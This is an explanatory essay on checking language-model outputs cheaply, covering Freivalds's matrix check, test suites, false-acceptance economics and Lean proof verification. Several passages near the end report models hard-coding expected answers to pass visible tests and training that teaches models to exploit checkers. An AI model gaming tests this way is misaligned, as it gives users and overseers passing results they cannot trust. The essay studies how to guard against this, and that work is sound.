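# Verifying language model outputs when checking is easier than solving: mathematical proofs, tested code and format conversion

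## What makes an output easier to check than to produce

Large language models, programs that generate text in response to a request, can write mathematical proofs and software and convert data files from one format to another. They make mistakes in all of these tasks, and a wrong proof often reads as smoothly as a right one. But a person or a simple program can check some outputs with a small fraction of the effort needed to produce them, and the user can then rely on the check instead of trusting the model. The economist Tom Cunningham (2025) pointed out in *LLM verification* that mathematicians and programmers already work this way. Mathematicians run model-written proofs through tools such as Lean, a programming language in which a machine can check every step of a proof. Programmers run model-written code against unit tests, short programs that call a piece of code and compare its result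 with the expected one.

The practice depends on solutions being easier to check than to produce. Checking is far easier than solving for some tasks, about as hard for others, and harder for a fair number.

### Sudoku, prime numbers and some vocabulary

A sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid with some digits already printed. The solver fills in the rest so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit from 1 to 9 once. A hard puzzle can take an hour of trial and error. Checking a finished grid means looking over the 27 rows, columns and boxes and comparing the grid with the digits printed in the original puzzle. That comparison is easy to forget, but without it the solution to a different puzzle would pass.

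The gap is much wider for factorising numbers. In *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, the mathematician John Cook (2024) imagines multiplying two prime numbers of 1000 digits each and asking someone to recover them from the product. Finding the primes is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second because it requires only one multiplication. The product has exactly two prime factors, so any two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to it must be those primes. Cook calls generative AI notoriously unreliable, but concludes that users can tolerate an unreliable solver when checking is far easier than solving.

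A few terms make such cases easier to compare. A *checker* is whatever accepts or rejects an output: a program, a test suite, another model or a person. A *specification* is the exact statement of what a correct output must satisfy. For the sudoku it includes the printed digits, so a checker that ignores them is using the wrong specification. A *false acceptance* is a wrong output that the checker accepts, and the false acceptance rate, *f*, is the share of wrong outputs it accepts. A *false rejection* is a correct output that the checker rejects, as when a program rejects a correct grid because the file ends with a blank line. A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong output, so even a checker that rejects everything is sound.

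Some answers are hard to check without extra information. For Cook's puzzle number, the answer "Yes, this 2000-digit number is the product of two primes" is correct but nearly useless, because the reader has no quick way to confirm it. If the answer includes the two primes, the reader can quickly confirm it by multiplying them and running a fast test that each is prime. The primes are a *certificate*, extra material given with an answer that lets a simple program confirm it.

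Computer scientists call the class of problems with this feature NP. A yes-or-no question is in NP if every "yes" has a certificate that a program can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's size. Most researchers believe that no program can answer every question in NP in polynomial time without a certificate, but nobody has proved it. The definition doesn't require certificates for "no" answers. For example, a filled grid proves that a sudoku has a solution, but nobody knows a comparably short proof that there is none for large versions of the puzzle.

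### A worked example: checking a matrix product

A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The school method for multiplying two square matrices A and B, each with n rows and n columns, combines each row of A with each column of B by multiplying the entries pair by pair and adding the results. The product has n² entries and each requires n multiplications, which makes n³ in all, or 10⁹ for n = 1000. Faster methods exist, and *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) puts the best theoretical growth rate at about n^2.37.

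In 1977 the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check whether C is the product of two n × n matrices, A and B, without computing the true product. The checker flips a coin n times and records the results as a column r of 0s and 1s. It multiplies B by r, then A by the resulting column, and separately multiplies C by r. If the two final columns agree, it accepts. Because A(Br) equals (AB)r, the checker can find the true product times r without multiplying two matrices together. According to *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification* (2017), one round takes three matrix-by-column multiplications, each taking about n² operations. For n = 1000, the total is about 3 × 10⁶ operations, roughly three hundred times fewer than the school method requires.

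A correct C always passes. A wrong C passes with probability at most 1/2, and the proof, which Rao (2023), in *Lecture 13*, sets out in a few lines, needs only school algebra. Let D be the difference AB − C. If C is wrong, D has at least one entry that is not zero; say it stands in row i and column j, and call it dᵢⱼ. The checker accepts only if Dr is zero in every position, so in particular the i-th position must be zero:

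dᵢ₁r₁ + dᵢ₂r₂ + … + dᵢₙrₙ = 0

Suppose every coin except the j-th has landed. Every term except the j-th is then fixed, so the equation holds only if rⱼ equals minus the sum of those terms divided by dᵢⱼ. The j-th coin gives 0 or 1 with equal chance, and at most one of those can be the required value. So the equation fails and the checker rejects at least half the time.

A two-by-two case shows that the bound can be exact. Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose a model returns 51 in place of 50. There are four possible columns r:

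| r | A(Br) | Cr | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | reject |

A single round can miss half of all errors, but the rounds are independent, so the checker can repeat them and accept only if every round agrees. *Symbolic Execution for Randomized Programs* (2022) bounds the chance of missing an error after k rounds at (1/2)ᵏ. Twenty rounds on the thousand-row matrices take about 6 × 10⁷ multiplications, roughly one-seventeenth as many as the school method, and miss a wrong product less than once in a million times (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Choosing the random numbers from a larger range reduces the error further. *Maverick* (2026), which applies the check to language-model computation that a user has outsourced to someone else's machines, draws the entries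 of r from a finite number system, and a single round then errs with probability at most one divided by the size of that system.

The guarantee holds for every wrong matrix, whether the error is a slip in one entry or a deliberate forgery, because the probability comes from the checker's own random choices. Fixed checks lack this property. For example, if a checker compares only the row and column sums with their expected values, anyone can add 1 to two opposite corners of a rectangle of entries and subtract 1 from the other two without changing any sum. The *Gaussian Variant* paper points out more generally that, in a well-known checksum scheme, the number of constraints grows in proportion to n while the number of entries grows with n², so larger matrices leave more room for undetectable errors.

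Whoever produces C must not know r beforehand, or they could tailor a wrong answer to pass the check. The arithmetic must also be exact, because computers ordinarily round decimals, and a strict comparison would then reject correct products. *Efficiently Correcting Matrix Products* (2016) credits Freivalds with opening up the study of "certifying algorithms", which deliver results in a form that others can confirm. It also shows that if a product has at most one wrong entry, a program can correct it in time of order n².

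The saving disappears when the problem shrinks to a matrix times a single column. *Maverick* notes that the check then takes about n² operations, as does the multiplication itself. Any checker must at least read the problem and the proposed answer, so checking saves little or no work when solving takes little more work than reading.

### Where the gap is wide, narrow or reversed

In his 2025 essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei sorts everyday tasks by how hard they are to check compared with how hard they are to solve. His examples of tasks that are easier to check include sudoku, crosswords and BrowseComp, a set of research questions whose answers may take hundreds of web pages to find but only a quick search to confirm. Another is writing the code behind a site such as Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years, although any layperson can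 quickly see whether the site works.

The website is the weakest of his cases. A visitor can quickly check that photographs load and comments post, but can't tell whether the site leaks passwords or would fail with a million people using it. The visitor is checking a much smaller specification than the one the engineers had to meet.

Wei puts tasks that take about as much effort to check as to solve in the middle of the range. One is adding two 900-digit numbers, because the addition is hardly more work than reading the digits. Some data-processing programs also belong there, since understanding someone else's script well enough to trust it can take as long as writing a new one. Other tasks are harder to check than to produce. Checking every factual claim in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet can be proposed in a sentence but takes years to test. Martin Monperrus's rule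 is never to pair "an infinite producer with a finite checker". He describes this problem in scientific publishing, where a model can now generate a whole paper in minutes, including figures and citations, while each submission takes up hours of a reviewer's time.

Wei's most practical observation is that preparation can change a task's place on this scale. Marking a competition mathematics problem from scratch is laborious, but an answer key makes it trivial. Reading code for mistakes is tedious, but somebody who has already written test cases with good coverage can check each candidate program in seconds, which is how the programming-exercise site LeetCode operates. Sometimes preparation helps only in part. A list of famous Dutch footballers speeds up checking an answer to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but a checker that relied on the list alone would falsely reject any correct answer missing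 from it.

Preparing a check also takes work, which is worthwhile mainly when many outputs will go through the same check. Writing an answer key for a single question requires already having the answer. But someone writing a test suite can describe what a program should do on chosen inputs without knowing how to write the program.

Wei proposes a "verifier's law": the ease of training an AI system to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five conditions for this: people agree on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions by how good they are as well as sort right from wrong. Finding the smallest hexagon that holds eleven unit hexagons meets all five. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that generates candidate programs and keeps the ones that score best,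 has made discoveries on this sort of task.

These conditions are for training and need some adjustment for a user with one output to check. The user doesn't need a ranking and can often wait an hour for a check, but agreement on what counts as correct and a verdict that tracks quality remain essential. Wei groups all the checker's errors under "noise", but a false acceptance and a false rejection have quite different consequences for the user. His evidence for the law is also weaker than it looks. He observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past decade were easy to check and that AI systems have since solved most of them. But researchers choose benchmarks because they are easy to check, so the benchmarks include few hard-to-check tasks for comparison.

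### Is checking easier in general?

John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), has argued that examples of this kind also suffer from a selection effect. In his account, people who have thought about NP tend to believe that checking is easier than solving, and they point to equations and passwords, where it plainly is. But those problems are in NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. The examples therefore support only the much weaker claim that checking is easier than solving *among problems where checking is easy*.

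He then offers a problem from outside the class, where producing an answer is easier than checking it. A program *halts* if it eventually stops. Writing one that halts is trivial, since a single line that prints a word is enough. But Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can correctly determine, for every program, whether it halts.

The halting example refutes the universal claim, but most replies in the comment thread asked how much it matters to somebody who wants to delegate work. One commenter said that the intuition comes from ordinary life and has little to do with NP, since reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and people catch fraud with a fraction of the effort that went into it. The same commenter compared the halting example to a request for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives is 6.000001 inches tall, measuring it is very hard, but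 the customer can ask for a taller one instead. Likewise, a user who wanted a program that halts can send back one whose halting depends on an unsolved question in mathematics. A checker can reject whatever it cannot confirm, so it doesn't have to decide every case, though it will wrongly reject some outputs.

The reply was that borderline cases are only part of the difficulty. Checking is hard when the checker must work for every possible input, and harder when somebody is trying to get a bad output past it. Asking the model to try again helps when the user notices something doubtful, but an adversary looks for outputs that pass the program's check and also look fine to the user, who then has no reason to send them back. On this view, reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every mistake.

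A reader who would never have found a bug can usually confirm it once shown where it is, because the bug itself is a short certificate that the code is flawed. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at AI companies, applies this idea in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, where one model points out possible bugs and a person judges whether they are real. But confirming bugs one at a time never establishes that none are left, since that is a claim about every input and usually comes with no certificate.

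The most useful reply is to change what the producer has to deliver. In Wentworth's example, the producer hands over only a program. If the user also demands a proof that the program halts, the checker only has to follow the proof and can reject any proof that is too long or obscure. The same approach works for Cook's primes. Anyone can multiply two large primes, but someone who sees only the product has no fast way to confirm that it has exactly two prime factors. If the producer supplies the primes as well, the product is easy to check. Ease of checking therefore depends partly on what the user asks for, and a model can write a certificate, such as the proof or the primes in these examples, as well as an answer.

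Certificates do not resolve Wentworth's wider doubt. In a 2024 follow-up, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he contrasts his view with that of Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, who in Wentworth's account thinks that checking is generally easy. In the discussion below the post, Wentworth says that most real-world problems lie outside NP. One of his examples is choosing the refrigerator that best serves his long-term values. He could not write down a test for the right refrigerator, and a formal proof that one was the best would not help him, because he could not tell whether its assumptions about his values were true. Another example is checking a large block of C code from a contractor. Tools exist to prove that such code does what the customer wants, but specifying what the customer wants in a language the tools accept can take at least as much work as writing the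 code.

Commenters replied that the two examples lack a specification and reveal little about how hard checking is. Counting all the solutions of a logical formula is hard in the technical sense, but the task is well defined and anyone can describe a slow procedure for it, whereas nobody can describe any procedure for the refrigerator. Another commenter noted that someone writing code can keep to techniques he understands, while someone checking code has to deal with whatever he is given. This gives the writer an advantage, which a user can reduce by refusing code that is needlessly hard to follow.

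The objection about specifications seems to me to have no such remedy, because a checker can only compare an output with a requirement that somebody has stated. Much of that requirement can be written down for a proof or a file conversion. Writing it down for the refrigerator is hopeless, and most software falls somewhere in between.

### Models that judge better than they write

Researchers also use the phrase "verification is easier than generation" to mean that a language model is often more accurate at judging whether a given answer is right than at producing the answer. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) call this the generation-verification gap and divide it into three classes.

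Sudoku and matrix products illustrate the *computational* gap. Davidson and colleagues trace it to the distinction between P and NP and write that for many problems solving is "provably harder" than checking. That overstates what mathematicians know, because nobody has proved that P and NP differ. Even for matrices, nobody has ruled out a multiplication method whose running time grows barely faster than n². The gap is between the best known methods for solving and checking, which is enough for practical purposes.

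The *factual* gap is the difference between recalling a fact and recognising it. A model may fail on "What is the capital of France?" and still answer "Is Paris the capital of France?" correctly. This gap comes from how training stores facts in the model, not from the task itself, since a person with an atlas does the same work for both questions. The *aesthetic* gap is the ability to recognise fine prose without being able to write it. There is no agreed measure for settling whether such a judgement is right.

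Of the three gaps, only the computational one lets a user hand the check to a simple program whose correctness doesn't depend on any model. The other two rely on the model's own judgement, whose reliability has to be tested by experiment. In one such experiment, Davidson and colleagues invented facts, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and trained models from four open families on them, at two sizes each. In every family the models learned to recognise the facts before they could produce them, and when training moved on to unrelated material, recognition faded more slowly than production.

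A high score for judging answers doesn't always show that a model can tell right from wrong. If nine in ten candidate answers are correct, a model that always says "yes" is right 90 per cent of the time and has an f of 1. The score also depends on how plausible the wrong candidates are, since "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Davidson and colleagues therefore tested equally on right and wrong candidates and used plausible wrong ones.

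Their last experiment replaced the answer to a factual question with a new one and trained the models only on the new version. The models then gave the new answer when asked to produce one, but when asked to judge answers, they accepted both the new one and the old one. A model in that state is a poor checker for anything that has recently changed, because it will accept the outdated answer.

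## Deciding whether a check is worth relying on

Most checkers accept some wrong outputs. A user can still rely on one if few enough of them get through and each does little enough damage. The decision has five steps:

1. Write down what a correct output must satisfy. It's best to do this before seeing any output, since a plausible answer tempts people to settle for whatever requirement it happens to meet.
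2. Find a checker for that specification, or for as much of it as possible.
3. Estimate what the checker costs to run and its false acceptance rate, f.
4. List the requirements that the check leaves uncovered.
5. Accept the outputs that pass, reject them, or add a second check aimed at the uncovered requirements.

An exercise in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python programming problems, shows why the fourth step matters. The task is to write a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The tests supplied with the exercise take almost no time to run, but their lists contain only whole numbers. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) shows a model-written answer that passes these tests even though it converts every number to a whole number, so that 2.5 comes back as 2. One extra test with a decimal would catch the mistake.

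Even thorough test suites can have such gaps. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (2026), models wrote post-conditions, which are formal statements of what must be true when a program finishes. The hand-written tests had full branch coverage, meaning that they exercised both outcomes of every decision in the code. Additional, automatically generated tests still found errors in 32 of the Claude 3.7 answers that had passed the hand-written tests, or 9.6 per cent.

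### What a pass is worth

Suppose a model attempts 10,000 equally difficult tasks and gets a share p of them right. The checker accepts a share c of the right outputs and a share f of the wrong ones. Then 10,000 × pc outputs are right and pass, while 10,000 × (1 − p)f are wrong and pass. The chance that a passed output is right is the first number divided by the sum of the two:

pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

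With c = 0.95, three cases look like this:

| p | f | Right and passed | Wrong and passed | Chance that a pass is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 5,700 | 400 | 93% |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 475 | 950 | 33% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 475 | 9.5 | 98% |

The first two rows use the same checker, which works well on tasks that the model usually gets right. On the harder tasks, 95 per cent of the outputs are wrong, and a tenth of those pass the check, outnumbering all the right ones. Hard tasks therefore need stricter checkers. For 95 per cent of the outputs that pass to be right, f can be as high as 7.5 per cent when p is 0.6, but no more than about 0.26 per cent when p is 0.05.

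False rejections reduce the value of a pass much less than false acceptances do. If c falls from 0.95 to 0.5 in the last row, an answer that passes is still right 96 per cent of the time, though the user needs about twice as many attempts to get a pass. Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, found a similar asymmetry in an experiment where many maths problems shared a fixed budget of attempts and each problem left the queue once the checker accepted an answer. On one hard set, the model got 1.3 per cent of attempts right. With an error-free checker, using a related model's past results to choose which problem to try next raised the share solved by 11.1 percentage points. The gain was 12.1 points when the checker rejected a fifth of right answers, but it fell to 6.7 points with an f of 2 per cent and 0.6 points with an f of 5 per cent.

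A very low c is still a problem, because a checker that rejects everything is useless. A standard grading program for school maths problems looks for the words "The answer is" followed by a number. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that this program marks many correct answers wrong because they use other words. *VerifierBench* (2026) studied checkers written by models and found that between 88 and 96 per cent of each model's false rejections came from checkers that rejected every test case. Trying a new checker on a few outputs known to be right exposes this fault in minutes.

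### Sampling until something passes

In the middle row of the table, a user who keeps sampling until an output passes the check gets a right answer only 33 per cent of the time. About one attempt in seven passes, so even a weak model soon produces something the checker accepts. But each attempt has a 0.0475 probability of being right and passing, and a 0.095 probability of being wrong and passing. Wrong passes are therefore twice as likely as right ones, and a rejection doesn't change those probabilities for the next attempt.

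*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an exact formula for the chance of ending up with a right answer when the number of attempts is limited to N. It multiplies the chance that a passing answer is right by the chance that at least one attempt passes, which is 1 − (1 − a)ᴺ, where a = pc + (1 − p)f is the acceptance rate. In the 33 per cent case, the result is 5 per cent after one attempt, 26 per cent after ten and 33 per cent after fifty, and further attempts barely change it.

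That calculation treats every task as equally hard. When a batch mixes easy and hard tasks, a pass becomes less trustworthy with each retry. Stroebl and colleagues estimated that 58 per cent of HumanEval tasks were easy for the model Llama 3.1 8B, which got them right 87 per cent of the time, and that the rest were hard, with a success rate of 13 per cent. They put f at 0.25 and c at 1. On those figures, a pass on the first attempt is right 84 per cent of the time, a pass on the second 58 per cent and a pass on the third 42 per cent. The rate falls because most of the easy tasks have already passed, and a pass on a hard task is right only 37 per cent of the time. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) also found that false acceptances made up a larger share of passes on problems that took more attempts. These results are a reason to cap the number of retries and to check an output more closely if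 it passed late.

Newer models have overtaken those in the 2024 study by Stroebl and colleagues, but its main experiment is still the clearest demonstration of the problem. The study used HumanEval's original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, to decide whether the programs that passed were correct. It repeated this with MBPP, another collection of simple exercises. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task for HumanEval and 50 for MBPP. Among programs that passed the original tests, the weaker models had a larger share of wrong ones. For many of the weaker models, even the programs that passed were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy.

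The researchers then scored each right program as 1, subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed, and gave 0 if nothing passed. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted, even though the score did not penalize extra attempts. With a high enough penalty, the best number of attempts was zero. These limits vary between models. As attempts increased, the share of passing programs that were wrong rose steeply for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, and the researchers could not explain the difference. A subset of tasks with poor tests accounted for much of the gap between weak and strong models, which suggests that better tests for those tasks would have narrowed it.

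Iyengar later measured f, the share of wrong programs that pass, for 17 models on the same benchmark. It rose with the model's ability, from 1.5 per cent for Vicuna-7B to 31 per cent for GPT-4o. The paper presents this as a replication of the 2024 result, but Stroebl's team had measured the share of passed programs that were wrong, which was higher for weak models. Both results can be true because nearly everything a weak model writes is wrong. Suppose that the checker never rejects a right program. If a weak model is right 5 per cent of the time and f is 1.5 per cent, 78 per cent of the programs that pass are right. If a strong model is right 90 per cent of the time and f is 31 per cent, 97 per cent of them are right.

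One likely reason for the rise in f is that strong models make fewer obvious mistakes. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as writers with 15 as checkers and found that weaker writers made more surface errors that are easy to reject, such as self-contradictions. An f measured with an older model may therefore be too low for its successor. Iyengar found that adjusting the pass mark for each model removed the effect for checkers that give a score, but a fixed set of pass-or-fail tests has no pass mark to adjust.

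### Counting the cost

Let g be the cost of generating one output and v the cost of checking it. A user who retries until something passes needs 1/a attempts on average, so each accepted output costs (g + v)/a. Some accepted outputs are wrong, and each of those causes a loss L. Delegating the task to the model pays when

(g + v)/a + L × (1 − p)f/a < the cost of doing the work oneself

The fraction (1 − p)f/a is the chance that a passed output is wrong. For the easier task in the table, p = 0.6, c = 0.95 and f = 0.10, so the acceptance rate is 0.57 + 0.04 = 0.61. If g is $0.50, v is $0.10 and L is $100, the attempts cost $0.60/0.61, or $0.98, and the expected loss is $100 × 0.04/0.61, or $6.56, for a total of about $7.54. If the work would take the user an hour, delegation is almost certainly worthwhile.

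Most of the $7.54 comes from errors that get through, so a cheaper model would save little. Even free generation would save only $0.82, while halving f would save $3.13. Without any check, the user would pay $0.50 for the output and expect to lose $40 from errors.

On the harder task, with p = 0.05 and f still 0.10, the total rises to about $71. The strict checker, with f = 0.001, lowers it to about $14, although the user needs 21 attempts on average instead of seven. That checker would still be the cheaper choice if each run cost $2.80 instead of $0.10.

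The result depends heavily on L, the cost of a wrong output, which is often the hardest number to estimate. If doing the easier task by hand costs $40, delegating it is worthwhile as long as L is less than about $595. A bug in a private script may waste a few minutes, while one in a payment system can cost far more than $595. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison adds L times the user's own error rate to the cost of doing the work by hand. The cost of preparing the check, such as writing the tests, should be divided by the number of outputs it will be used on and added to the cost of delegating.

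*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) compares the expected cost of getting a correct solution from a model with the labour cost of an expert solving the same problem. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) examine whether models under human oversight can do tasks from 44 occupations more cheaply and quickly than experts working alone. When a checker is imperfect, the user's loss from wrong outputs can easily exceed both the model's fee and the cost of checking.

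The formula also assumes that the user can try again after a rejection. With only one attempt, a check can reduce the number of tasks solved. Iyengar examined a system that repairs faults in real software, with a language model judging each repair. One unchecked attempt fixed 32.5 per cent of the faults. Accepting only repairs that the judge rated at least 0.5 out of 1 lowered this to 25.1 per cent, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and nothing replaced them. Such a check may still be worth having if a bad repair does more harm than no repair.

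### Why f is often higher than the estimate

The direct way to estimate f is to run the checker on outputs known to be wrong and count how many pass. A small sample cannot show that f is very low. If none of 100 wrong outputs passes, f could still be about 3 per cent, and at p = 0.05 only 62 per cent of the outputs that pass would be correct. To show with 95 per cent confidence that f is below 0.001, the checker would have to reject all of about 3,000 wrong outputs. For very hard tasks, it is therefore better to have a checker with a proven bound on its error rate, such as Freivalds's matrix check.

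Several outputs for the same task give less information about a checker's errors than the same number of outputs from different tasks. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined sets of eight answers to the same maths prompt and found that the checker tended to make the same error throughout a set. Each set gave about as much information about the checker's errors as 1.7 independent answers. A sample for estimating f should therefore cover many tasks.

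Even a large sample can mislead if its mistakes differ from the ones the model will make in use. One cause is that the generator and the checker share errors. Suppose a user asks for numbers "between 1 and 10" and the model wrongly leaves out 10. If the same model then writes the tests, it may repeat the mistake, and the faulty program will pass. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) measured a related problem by showing models faulty code and asking them to write tests for it. Only about 3 per cent of the tests failed on the faulty code and passed on the corrected version, as a useful test should. Many of the others confirmed the faulty behaviour. Writing tests from the specification, without showing the model the code, is safer.

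A model from another company may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do so more often. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although there is no publicly stated link between them.

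Shared errors also limit what a second check can add. In the hard task, an output that passes one check has a 33 per cent chance of being right. If a second check has the same c and f and makes its errors independently of the first, an output that passes both has an 83 per cent chance of being right. If the two checks always make the same errors, the chance stays at 33 per cent.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) uses theory and simulated data to work out how much repeated checks help when their verdicts are partially correlated. In the main example, half the outputs are right, each check accepts 30 per cent of the wrong ones on average, no check rejects a right one, and the correlation between two checks' verdicts on a wrong output is 0.3. An output that passes five checks is right 95.3 per cent of the time, compared with 99.8 per cent if the checks were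 independent. Earlier checks remove the errors that are easy to catch, so the errors that reach later checks are mostly ones that this kind of check tends to miss.

Some errors may pass every check of a given kind. If 1 per cent of wrong outputs are like this and p is 0.05, at most 84 per cent of the outputs that pass will be right, however many such checks are run. Han therefore recommends adding a different kind of check rather than more of the same kind. For example, after a model reviews some code, a user might run it. Han also advises measuring f on the generator's own mistakes, because a checker that catches invented errors may still miss the ones the generator tends to make.

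The estimate also fails when *something optimises the output to pass the check*. If the model can see the tests, receives each failure message or has trained on the checker's verdicts, this optimisation can favour any output that passes, even a wrong one. For example, models have passed visible coding tests by storing the expected answers in their programs instead of solving the problem. Because such outputs are shaped to pass the checker, f is higher than it was on ordinary mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect checker can teach a model to exploit the checker's weaknesses. Repeated sampling from an unchanged model doesn't have this effect, because each new attempt is still an ordinary attempt at the task.

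If f rises from 0.10 to 0.50 on the easier task, the chance that a passing output is correct drops from 93 to 74 per cent, and the total cost rises from $7.54 to about $27. The pass rate rises from 61 to 77 per cent, so a user who watches only that figure would think the model had improved. Feedback also helps models fix real mistakes, which raises p, and a user can't separate the two effects using the pass rate alone. A second set of tests can be used to separate them, provided that neither the tests nor their results are ever shown to the model.

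Freivalds's matrix check doesn't have this weakness as long as its coin flips stay secret. Neither does a proof assistant, which accepts only valid proofs of the statement it receives, apart from rare bugs in its kernel, the small part that decides whether a proof is valid. With any other checker, a user who lets a model revise its work based on the check's results should estimate f again on outputs from that process.

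## Checking a machine-written proof with a proof assistant

In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which holds that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the one grocers use to stack oranges. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* spent four years on it and, according to Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática*, would say only that they were 99 per cent sure it was right. Hales then started Flyspeck, a project to check the proof by machine. It took from January 2003 to August 2014 because people had to write out every step in a form that a machine could follow.

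Language models can now write formal proofs, and a proof assistant checks them the same way it checks proofs written by people. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had a five-year project to put a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean. AI did the work in 11 days, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, recalled in Superinteressante's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática*.

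### Proofs as terms

Lean is a proof assistant, a program for writing mathematics in a form that a machine can check. It borrows from programming the idea that every value has a *type*, such as whole number for 7 or text for "seven". Lean treats a mathematical statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a *term*, or value, of that type. Logicians call this link the Curry–Howard correspondence, as The Indian Express' *As AI solves complex maths problems, researchers ask* explains. Lean can therefore check a proof by checking that the term has the statement as its type.

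The following example, adapted from the encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)*, fits on two lines:

```
theorem swap (A B : Prop) : A ∧ B → B ∧ A :=
  fun ⟨hA, hB⟩ => ⟨hB, hA⟩
```

The top line states the theorem that for any two statements A and B, if "A and B" holds, then "B and A" holds. The bottom line is the proof, a function that takes a proof of "A and B", splits it into a proof of A (called hA) and a proof of B (called hB), and returns them in the opposite order.

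Lean's kernel checks the proof by working out the type of this function. Since hB proves B and hA proves A, the pair ⟨hB, hA⟩ has type B ∧ A. The whole function therefore has type A ∧ B → B ∧ A, which matches the top line, so the kernel accepts the proof. If the proof returned ⟨hA, hB⟩ instead, its type would be A ∧ B → A ∧ B, which doesn't match, and the kernel would reject it.

The kernel sometimes has to calculate before it can compare two types. To confirm that 2 + 2 = 4, it reduces the left side to 4, which matches the right side. Some proofs rely on long calculations of this kind, so a short proof can take a long time to check.

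Hardly anyone writes a long proof as a term by hand. People use *tactics*, commands such as "split this goal into two parts", and a much larger program called the elaborator turns them into a term. The same article proves the theorem with the single tactic `grind`, which searches for a proof automatically. The search may be slow or full of bugs, and a model may have guessed the entire proof, but none of this matters if the kernel accepts the finished term. *Lecture 14* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026) describes the design as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proof terms. The term is a certificate, like the two prime factors that make Cook's 2000-digit number easy to check.

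### Gaps and axioms

An author who hasn't finished a proof can write `sorry` in place of the missing part. Lean accepts this placeholder as a proof of anything and prints a warning, so that people can work on the rest of a project first. The danger is that another theorem may use the unfinished one:

```
theorem helper : 2 + 2 = 5 := sorry
theorem result : 2 + 2 = 5 := helper
```

Lean's editor displays two blue check marks beside a finished theorem. They appear beside `result`, whose own proof has no gap, but not beside `helper`. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* warns about this case and recommends the command `#print axioms result`. An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, and the command lists every axiom that a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. Here the list includes `sorryAx`, which shows that `result` depends on an unfinished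 proof.

Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs only three axioms. `propext` makes two statements equal if each implies the other. `Classical.choice` picks a member from any collection known to be nonempty. `Quot.sound` makes equivalent objects equal once they are grouped by that equivalence, as 1/2 and 2/4 become the same fraction. Any other axiom a proof uses needs an explanation, because an author can declare the theorem itself as an axiom.

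The axiom `Lean.trustCompiler` means that some step relied on running compiled code. This is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but it adds the compiler to the trusted base, which is everything that must be correct for a pass to mean anything. Since version 4.29, the tactics that do this have instead added a separate axiom for each such calculation. Outside checkers don't have access to the compiler and can't check these proofs, so a user who wants an independent check can ask the model to avoid these tactics.

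### From a check mark to an independent verdict

How much checking a proof needs depends on where it came from. The Lean Language Reference distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which contain code meant to mislead the user or exploit a bug. It puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. This precaution is sensible even without harmful intent, because training can reward any proof that passes the checker, valid or not.

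In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on his blog Xena, Buzzard sets out four questions that users should ask about machine-written proofs: does the Lean statement match the theorem in ordinary language, does the code compile, does it prove that exact statement, and does it exploit a flaw in Lean? A human reader has to answer the first question, and the steps below assume that this has been done and the statements match.

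*Compiling* the project runs the elaborator and the kernel over every file. Like the blue check marks, a build without errors or warnings assures the user that the theorem's own proof has no gaps and that no buggy tactic has produced an invalid term. But Lean files can contain programs that run during compilation and could, for example, delete the user's files. The build should therefore run in a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps programs from reaching the rest of the machine.

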